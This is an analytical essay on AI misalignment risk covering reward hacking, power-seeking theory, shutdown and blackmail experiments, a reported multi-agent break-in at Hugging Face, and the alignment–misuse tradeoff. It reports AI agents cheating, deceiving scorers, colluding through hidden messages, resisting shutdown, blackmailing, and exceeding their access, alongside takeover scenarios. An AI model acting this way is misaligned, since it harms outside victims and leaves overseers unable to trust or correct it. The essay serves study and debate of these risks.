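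These rates depend on the test almost as much as on the model. Opus 5.5 cheats nearly three times as often on *CheatBench* as on Gray Swan's scenarios, probably because the two tests offer different temptations and count different things as cheating. A low score is also limited evidence of honesty because, as *CheatBench* points out, it means only that the agent did not take the opportunities the researchers planted. Still, the best recent results are much better than one would expect if training could not instil any respect for people's intentions.

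Even an agent that cheats at only 0.8 per cent of such opportunities has a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992^100) of cheating at least once in 100 of them, if each is independent. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models in AISI's tests described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often presented forbidden actions as permitted. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding of the rules.

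Do more capable models cheat more? AISI found no clear link and thinks that training methods matter a lot. The other studies that Rogero reviews disagree with each other. This does not contradict the geoengineering table, which implies that a stronger search finds more extreme ways to cheat, not that it cheats more often. On that point the history is less comforting. The boat drove in circles, whereas one of the models in AISI's tests ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's own evaluation infrastructure. (The Institute had set up the task wrongly, so it had no legitimate solution.)

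### From cheating to larger harms

Gray Swan argues that a model that cheats when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* supports this with an experiment that used 8,993 synthetic tasks. After training on cheating that did only minor harm, the model cheated successfully much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm.

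Pressure can also make models more likely to choose harmful actions. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which the safe way of doing a task keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. The models, which are now old, chose the harmful option 18.6 per cent of the time without pressure and 46.9 per cent of the time with it. When the researchers gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name, models used it far more, even though they had information about its consequences. This suggests some of their caution was a reaction to alarming words.

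A model that learns to cheat doesn't always behave badly in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily. But like the ordinary model, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Amodei described an earlier Anthropic finding in which a model that learned to cheat took up other destructive behaviour as well. The newer result is reassuring about a chatbot that talks to ordinary users, but less so about a powerful agent on a large project with a measurable target, because such an agent might treat the whole project as a graded task.

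The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious known case of cheating that harmed outsiders. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when this caused a crash. It revoked their access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face and several other victims. According to METR's investigation, about 700 agents joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored.

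Hundreds of agents attacked real companies over something as trivial as a test score, which makes one step of the misalignment scenario hard to dismiss. No one at OpenAI wanted this, and the agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, and the case is not evidence that the models had a lasting ambition to gain power.

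## Why systems with different goals might all seek power

A machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to prove theorems have different goals, but both need electricity, and neither can do anything after someone switches it off. The misalignment scenario relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as securing electricity and staying switched on. Developers can usually repair a faulty system once they notice the fault, so a bad goal leads to catastrophe only if something stops them. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think the system itself might try to stop them.

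The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the modern version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). By a "drive" he means a tendency that a system will have unless somebody specifically counteracts it. His example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argues, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, and the two lists overlap in four goals:

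- **Self-preservation.** Most goals are more likely to be met if the agent is still there to work on them. Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.
- **Keeping its goals.** Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.
- **Gaining resources.** Energy, materials, money and computers are useful for almost any project.
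- **Improving itself.** A better planner gets more of whatever it is planning for.

An agent could behave this way without fearing death or loving power. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions. An agent has little reason to survive if a successor would pursue the same goal better, and it might change its own goals if others could read them and would trust it more afterwards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system can show how a design mistake turns into a conflict. The system maximises revenue plus engagement, and ends with a score of 14.1 and a miserable community. Its developers notice, and decide to make it also count variety and well-being. The best result under the new goal is 5 for each of the four features, which scores only 10 under the old one. A system that maximises only the old score therefore loses 4.1 points if the developers go ahead. If it understands what they are planning,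 it has a reason to hide the damage or block the change, even without any hostility towards them. A real recommendation system has no concept of its developers, which is one reason this problem applies to more capable systems.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues express part of this argument mathematically. They model an agent that moves between the states of a small world and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

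Suppose an AI can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Nobody knows its goal, so give each of the four outcomes a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are available only to an AI that stays on, so

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

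If staying on led to *n* outcomes, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 outcomes. This is because most of the outcomes the AI might want require it to stay on, not because it values staying on for its own sake.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

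Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting there, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before. E is the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in whatever outcome it reaches, the shut-down AI has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The AI that stays on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

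The theorem does not assume that the rewards are independent. For any goal that gives the four outcomes different rewards, there are 24 ways to arrange those rewards, and 18 of them put the highest reward on an outcome reached by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for environments with a certain symmetry, in which the options left open by one action include a copy of the options left open by another. Shutdown often meets this condition because it leaves so few options.

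"Most goals" therefore means most arrangements of the rewards, not most of the goals that training tends to produce. This difference can reverse the result. In the small case, suppose the reward for shutdown ranges evenly from 0 to 2 while the others still range from 0 to 1. Half the time the shutdown reward is above 1 and is always the highest, and in the other half it is the highest one time in four. Shutdown is now best with probability 5/8, and staying on with probability 3/8. Developers who successfully train a model to accept shutdown are changing the distribution in this way.

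The theorem also assumes an agent that knows how its world works and always acts optimally, which no trained model does. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that the tendency to seek power holds even when decisions are far from optimal, if the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings would make it pursue a different outcome equally well. The traffic program was retargetable because it served whatever score its designers gave it. Which settings training will produce remains an open question.

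### From keeping options open to taking over

The theorem uses "power" in a modest sense, roughly the ability to keep options open. An AI that refuses to be switched off in the middle of a job has more power than one that accepts, and an AI with a spare battery has more than one without. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. He seems clearly right about the theorems. Showing that an AI would take control of the world, and not just keep its options open, requires further claims about how much power is worth having and what an AI would have to give up to get it.

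J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on the list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

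In a footnote to *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set aside Gallow's objection. They say that he deals mostly with single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would involve a sequence of them, and that his short discussion of sequences does not contradict instrumental convergence. Their focus on sequences is reasonable, since resources are useful mainly for what an agent does next. But the bias Gallow finds in sequences is the same bias towards having more choices as in the small case above, and it has the same limits.

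They give more space to Nathaniel Sharadin, who objects that an action's usefulness always depends on the alternatives. Seizing enormous power may help an agent more than doing nothing, but the agent will do it only if it also helps more than seeking a moderate amount of power or working directly on the goal. Specialised methods often work better than general ones, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits.

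Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for a sufficiently superior AI, the benefits of seeking power would be very high and the drawbacks small. They also point out that agents don't restrict themselves to the most effective means. Drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people look after their health in other ways too. An AI that can do many things at once could work on its goal directly while also seeking power. They put the most emphasis on open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which have no limit in space or time. An agent with a limited goal, such as "have fun tonight", would soon run out of uses for more power.

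In a made-up example, an AI can either cooperate with people and achieve a result worth 80, or try to take over and get a result worth 0 if it fails.

| Kind of goal | Value of a successful takeover | Takeover is better if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (100 is the most it can achieve) | 100 | 80% |
| Open-ended | 1,000 | 8% |
| Open-ended, on a vast scale | 1,000,000 | 0.008% |

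An AI with a limited goal should try to take over only if it is nearly sure of succeeding, while one with a vast goal should try at almost any chance of success. Designers therefore have a good reason to give systems limited goals, but Bostrom's example of an AI that never stops checking its paperclip count shows that a limit can be harder to impose than it looks. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents that pursue long, loosely defined projects. The calculation assumes that the agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and has no other objection to taking over.

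Christian Tarsney takes a roughly middle position in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals contains some truth but may not predict much, because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, whether it is better to control a port or a television station depends on whether the agent wants to move goods or change minds. The claim becomes more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would include control of both the port and the station.

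This fits both the table and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply, which assumes an AI that could take over easily. Instrumental convergence is then a weak guide to how AI models behave today and a stronger one to how a dominant superintelligence would behave. But a system might look harmless while its chances of taking over were poor, then become dangerous when they improved.

### Systems without a single goal

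Amodei's objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* applies to this whole picture. He says the pessimistic argument has a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and that real models are not so single-minded. If a model is more like a mix of humanlike characters, it may be a mistake to reason about it by asking what would help a maximiser.

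A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a post about the essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that this is a "carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. On this view, a powerful enough system would act like a ruthless sociopath however complicated its preferences are on paper. It matters more whether this is true of trained systems than whether it is a conclusion or an assumption. Arguments about ideal agents can't establish that it is true without a further argument that training moves systems towards the ideal.

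Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI might seek power even if it had no overall goal, only competing habits that different situations bring out. Reinforcement learning could well produce such an AI, since it need not make reward the system's aim. They argue that a system capable of doing most human work must be able to plan, because planning is the most flexible way to solve new problems, and that a system that plans will notice that power is useful. Even a system that ran entirely on habits could seek power, since training selects habits for how well they work. They add that many people, who are not single-minded maximisers either, would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

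This shows that having many goals does not guarantee safety, but it does not restore the original prediction. A planner that can work out that power is useful may also work out that seizing it would mean lying to people, which gives a model with some attachment to honesty a reason not to do it. People with mixed motives do seek power, but most seek only a modest amount, such as a promotion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that systems with competing habits or limited goals may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, and that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

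People who make this case also have an argument that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. People can flourish only in quite specific conditions, so a very powerful system with unknown goals is dangerous even if it has no particular tendency to seek power. Similarly, if superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and every theory about their intentions were flawed, nobody would conclude that we were safe. This is a good argument for caution but a much weaker one for expecting catastrophe, because developers know more about their models than anyone would know about the aliens.

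### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Researchers began testing for self-preservation in earnest in 2025. Palisade Research, which also ran the chess study, gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) report in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that several leading models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions told them not to. In some conditions the rate of interference reached 97 per cent.

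How often models interfered with shutdown depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. They interfered more when it suggested that they would never run again, which looks like self-preservation, but shutdown would also have kept them from finishing their task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this second explanation in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped resisting. Palisade found that clearer instructions did not stop every model it tested. Confusion about priorities probably explains much of the result, though not necessarily all of it.

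*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair. When the model's assigned goal conflicted with the firm's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

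The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options other than blackmail, and they put the executive's secret directly in front of it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. Critics can reasonably object that the scenario is contrived. That objection does not easily explain the difference between the two rates, because a model that was only acting out a story should not behave worse when it thinks the story is real.

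Some models still resorted to blackmail when there was no conflict over goals and replacement was the only threat. Omohundro's reasoning, the usual theory, does not easily explain this, because an AI's goal gives it much less reason to resist if it expects its replacement to continue the same work. The result fits better with an inherited habit of acting like a threatened character, which could be just as harmful to the executive.

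Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count models' behaviour in experiments like these, including attempts to disable oversight, as instrumentally convergent "on the most straightforward interpretation". They warn that much depends on whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects its internal processes.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first evidence from outside a fictional scenario came in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The exercise designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)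 describes what they found.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were taking part. By 13 July roughly 1,200 had taken part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out the correct answer to any of their tasks, but didn't submit it because they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly. So hundreds of them set out to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

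About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual hacking safeguards.

Parts of this look very much like instrumental convergence. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. But 66 were also seeking shared infrastructure or login details more broadly, and 44 were exploring to see what they could find. These classifications are rough, because the investigators had no time to check them in detail. Agents also wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the group. Without being asked, they worked to get better internet access and administrator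 control, often with no clear idea of how it would help with the task.

Self-preservation is harder to find. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large computing budget agreed after its peers pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". This is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom, who argue that survival matters to an agent only as far as it serves the agent's goal, but it is very unlike a machine fighting to stay alive. Another agent made the opposite choice, dropping an ambitious experiment on the scorer minutes before submitting because it estimated that the experiment was more likely to spoil its own submission than to help it.

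The agents generally knew that the attack was not allowed. One refused to take part because it was malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined in, and one explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

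METR acknowledges that its investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because the records were so long. These AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent they were reading about. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR can't rule out that they misled it. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse.

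### Two readings of the break-in

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected a few agents stealing an answer key. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. She thinks they will probably be able to do this within about six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of the company, and then of any governments and armies that had come to depend on it.

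The "50%" describes a feeling about how far the agents' conduct has moved, not a probability, and most of the remaining steps have never happened. Cotra says these agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". A reader's comment under her post suggests a simpler explanation than rogue agency. The system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped it do so. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so it is an alternative explanation only if the agents would have stopped once the task was over.

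An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose writers say they have no special expertise in AI, says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In its account, training rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the agents both to cheat and to hide it. They then applied what they had learned when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards off. It adds that every high-profile incident has involved models being tested in conditions meant to find their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

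Some details support this account. OpenAI's agents had already been passing messages without permission during training, and one of the company's researchers told the investigators that it had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Still, the investigators didn't study the training, so this causal explanation remains a plausible guess. Volition also doesn't matter to Omohundro's argument, which is about what a system does and applies equally to one that wants nothing in the human sense. The observation about test conditions is more useful because it suggests that the danger today depends on things a company can change, such as whether its tasks are solvable and whether its agents can reach each other.

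The break-in was one of several incidents. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a German programmers' wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left roughly 18,000 posts, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised messages.

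### Amodei's September warning

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had criticised pessimists for reasoning from incentives instead of evidence, but by September he had some evidence. He describes the Hugging Face agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" in a passage that Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length. He thinks a more capable swarm that was no worse aligned could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

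Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them to improve alignment. The first of his three proposed steps is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. The others are for companies to agree on safety standards, with government permission where competition law forbids it, and for democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), saw Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating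 power in Anthropic's hands. Anthropic would certainly gain from some of the rules it asks for, but that doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

Security experts doubted the forecast for better reasons, which Sabin (2026) collected in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing. A company can cut off agents that use its models, and attackers who use open models have to pay for the chips. Others thought the lesser version was already realistic. Rahul Madduluri of the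 security firm Doppel said persistent swarms could cause many billions in damage today, because they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers.

"The entire internet" was probably an overstatement, but the damage Amodei mentions doesn't depend on it. Lee's strongest point is about computing, but it applies best to criminals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and at its expense, so only OpenAI could have cut them off, and it hadn't noticed. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast is still unresolved.

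### A learned habit or a lasting drive

The behaviour so far has at least two possible explanations. Training may have given models a persistent habit of finishing tasks and earning scores, which leads them to gain power in the process. Or it may be starting to produce systems that seek power across many situations, even when no task requires it. The two explanations make different predictions, some of which can be tested.

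| Situation | A habit of finishing tasks predicts | A lasting drive for power predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is scoring the work | The behaviour fades | It continues | Anthropic's cheating-prone "Hacker Opus" refused to escape onto the internet unless it believed it would be graded |
| Power conflicts with the score | The agent takes the score | The agent takes the power | Mixed: one Hugging Face agent protected its score, while others gave up their runs for the group |
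| People say clearly that shutdown comes first | The agent accepts | It resists when it thinks it can succeed | Resistance vanished in Google DeepMind's test but not in all of Palisade's |
| The agent hides something | It hides it from the scorer | It hides it from people who could correct it | Hugging Face agents often planned to fool the scorer and automatic security checks, and very rarely people |

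On balance, the evidence favours the explanation that the agents acted from a simple habit of maximising their own scores. The most important exception is that they were willing to sacrifice those scores for the group, which such a habit doesn't explain. This willingness may be a by-product of training agents to work in teams, or a sign that their goals had become broader than anyone intended.

Training records could help show whether the misbehaviour came from a learned habit or a more general drive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If developers removed the episodes that rewarded cheating and the retrained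 model no longer misbehaved, that would be good evidence of a habit. If the behaviour still appeared in unfamiliar settings, or in a model never rewarded for it, a more general drive would be the better explanation.

Behavioural tests alone can't show whether a system has a lasting drive for power, because a system that had one would have a reason to hide it while it was weak. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it thought it was being tested, which shows that models can already behave differently under test, whatever the reason. Researchers would also need evidence from inside the model, such as the patterns of activity that OpenAI's team used to find the "toxic persona".

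Whether the system has a habit or a lasting drive affects what developers should do. Solvable tasks, better detection of cheating and clear instructions about shutdown might fix a habit. If the system has a lasting drive, the same measures could teach it to be more careful about getting caught, so developers would have to keep it contained while they looked for a way to remove the drive. Even if the break-in came only from a habit, it harmed real companies, so developers can't treat a habit as safe.

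## Why a system that obeys its operator is easier to misuse

If OpenAI's agents had reliably done what the company wanted, they would not have attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but they would have done so if the company had told them to. Training a system to obey reduces the danger of misalignment but can increase the danger of misuse. A system that ignores its operator is a poor weapon because nobody can rely on it to hit the right target or to stop afterwards, whereas a fully obedient system uses all its abilities for whoever controls it.

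### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an "AGI alignment dilemma". By AGI they mean a system that surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task, so their argument is about superintelligence. Such a system might take control of humanity if it is misaligned, but the people it obeys might use it to do the same if it is aligned. For the second risk, they draw on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who wrote in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". He thought people with a near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone.

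In their separate paper against racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover and misuse among several catastrophic risks, and argue that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Someone who dismisses takeover because they expect developers to solve alignment has, if anything, more reason to worry about misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless conclude that the two risks form a tradeoff, not a strict dilemma. Friederich's argument follows from the definition of alignment only if the system serves some people and ignores the rest. If a system were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there would by definition be nobody outside the group to harm. But people want incompatible things, so somebody would still have to decide how the system settles their conflicts.

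Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a long malicious plan for someone else. Another partly aligned system could obey one catastrophic request and still be dangerous in its own right.

It also matters whether a system's goals change when its operator's do. Under static alignment, the system keeps the goals its operator had at one time, and under dynamic alignment it follows the operator's goals as they change. If a health ministry trained a system to reduce disease, static alignment would make it hard for a later government to turn the system against the government's opponents, but also hard for the ministry to fix a mistake in the original goal. Dynamic alignment would make both easy.

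Other things being equal, more alignment tends to lower the risk of takeover but raise the risk of misuse. The size of these effects depends on the alignment method and on who can use the system.

### Obedience and intent

In its simplest form, the argument needs only two questions: whether the system obeys, and whether its operator means well.

| | Operator means well | Operator means ill |
|---|---|---|
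| System obeys | The operator gets what they want, and harm comes mainly from their own mistakes | The system carries out the harmful plan (misuse) |
| System does not obey | The system pursues goals that nobody wanted it to have (misalignment) | The operator's plan fails, but the system may cause a catastrophe of its own |

A system is reasonably safe only if it is obedient and its operator means well, and even then the operator may ask for something foolish. Disobedience can protect the world from a malicious operator, but whether it does depends on why the system disobeys. The table doesn't distinguish between a machine that ignores a murderer's orders because it wants to make paperclips and one that refuses because it objects to murder.

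The table also assumes that a system either obeys or doesn't. An autonomous weapon that attacks on command but ignores an order to stop combines the two bad outcomes. Most systems also have several operators. A developer trains the model, a company builds a product on it, and a customer gives it instructions. If they disagree, the model can't obey all of them.

A rough formula shows when more obedience helps:

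risk = (1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*

Here *a* is the chance that the system obeys, *t* is the chance that a disobedient system causes a catastrophe, and *m* is the chance that someone uses an obedient one to cause a catastrophe. Raising *a* lowers the risk only if *m* is smaller than *t*. If *t* is 20 per cent and *m* is 5 per cent, raising *a* from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the risk from 12.5 to 6.5 per cent. If *m* is instead 30 per cent, the same increase in *a* raises the risk from 25 to 29 per cent.

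The number of operators has a large effect on *m*. If each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe, *m* is about 5 per cent with 50 operators and 63 per cent with 1,000. With these invented figures, obedience does more harm than good once there are more than about 220 operators. This assumes the other operators can't stop an attacker. If they can, because their systems are equally powerful, many operators may be safer than a single unaccountable one.

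### Alignment techniques that could help a misuser

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about methods that train a model on feedback from people or other models. Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to everyone, including someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but a small amount of further training can undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without training for harmlessness.

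One of these methods is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. The method works with any list of principles, including bad ones. Anthropic, which invented the method, acknowledged in 2022 that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

A second kind of technique, representation engineering, changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or equally to do the reverse, as Wang and colleagues' work on the "toxic persona" showed.

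Corrigibility, a common aim in safety research, means that a system lets people correct it. This is valuable if the developers have made a mistake, but anyone who gains control of a fully corrigible system can change its purpose in the same way.

How much these techniques help a misuser depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it. Retraining it requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and changing its internal activity requires the kind of access that developers have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore regard misuse by the designers as the most straightforward case. The designers might be decent people acting under pressure from a government or an employer.

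They think that research on robustness may avoid the tradeoff. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or manipulative inputs, which makes the system harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over it. But a robust system with bad goals would be harder to correct. They also suggest AI control, which means methods for keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. More generally, they want researchers to look for ways to prevent takeover that don't also give people precise control over what a system does.

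Their case is plausible but, by their own account, speculative, and it covers only a few techniques. It is also unclear how much of the added danger comes from alignment research. Customers won't pay for a model that ignores them, so companies would try to make their models follow instructions even if nobody worried about AI takeover. If so, safety researchers add less to the risk of misuse than the argument suggests, although an obedient system is just as dangerous no matter who made it obedient.

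Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment, because even a technique that always increased misuse could be worth using if it reduced the chance of takeover by more. They also point to measures that should reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, letting outsiders assess models before release, and making developers liable for harm. These measures are probably the most useful part of the paper for governments, which could adopt them without knowing which risk is larger.

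### Restricted access, refusals and ethical judgment

The simplest answer to the tradeoff is to build an obedient system and restrict who can use it. Checking customers' identities and guarding the weights would reduce the number of operators in the calculation above. But the developers would still have access, and so would any government able to coerce them. Restricting access also concentrates power, and sole use of a superior model could make a coup easier.

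A developer can instead train a system to refuse certain acts no matter who asks. This offers some protection even against the developer's own staff, since models such as GPT-4 resisted harmful requests from their designers. A short list of forbidden acts is easy to state and test, but it can't cover every harmful plan, and someone may be able to split a forbidden project into requests that each look innocent. The designers can also retrain the model to drop a refusal, which is easier if they have made it corrigible.

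The most ambitious answer is to give a system good values and let it judge for itself. Such a system could recognise a harmful plan that nobody had listed in advance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a superhuman agent determined to resist misuse would probably succeed for the most part. That would be a great advantage if its values were right. If they were slightly wrong, the system could stop people from fixing them, because it might be unable to tell an attempt to correct it from an attempt to misuse it.

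### The virtuous AI experiments

*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compares obedience with independent judgment in experiments on three base models: Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large. The experiments used constitutional AI with two main ten-article constitutions, both based on Aristotle. Under the "virtuous" constitution, a model should judge every instruction instead of treating it as a command, and should find its own good in reasoning and acting well. Under the "subordinate" constitution, which follows Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, a model should obey "lawful and reasoned commands" and leave the choice of ultimate ends to people.

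The most complete results are for Qwen3.5-35B. The model answered each training question, then criticised and rewrote its answer three times according to one of the constitutions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 of these rewritten answers and 1,000 ordinary helpful ones. A control model was fine-tuned on only the helpful ones.

To test resistance to human control, researchers put 779 statements to each model, including one about wanting as much power as possible. They had another AI press the model, over several messages, to give up something such as computing access or freedom from supervision. They also placed the model in a fictional organisation whose emails announced a decision affecting the model's work, such as replacing it with a newer system or requiring a person to approve its actions.

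The misuse tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ten fictional workplaces. In each workplace, an expert had warned in writing that a plan was unlawful or unsafe, but managers had overruled the expert and told the model to issue the approval.

| Test (Qwen3.5-35B) | Control | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
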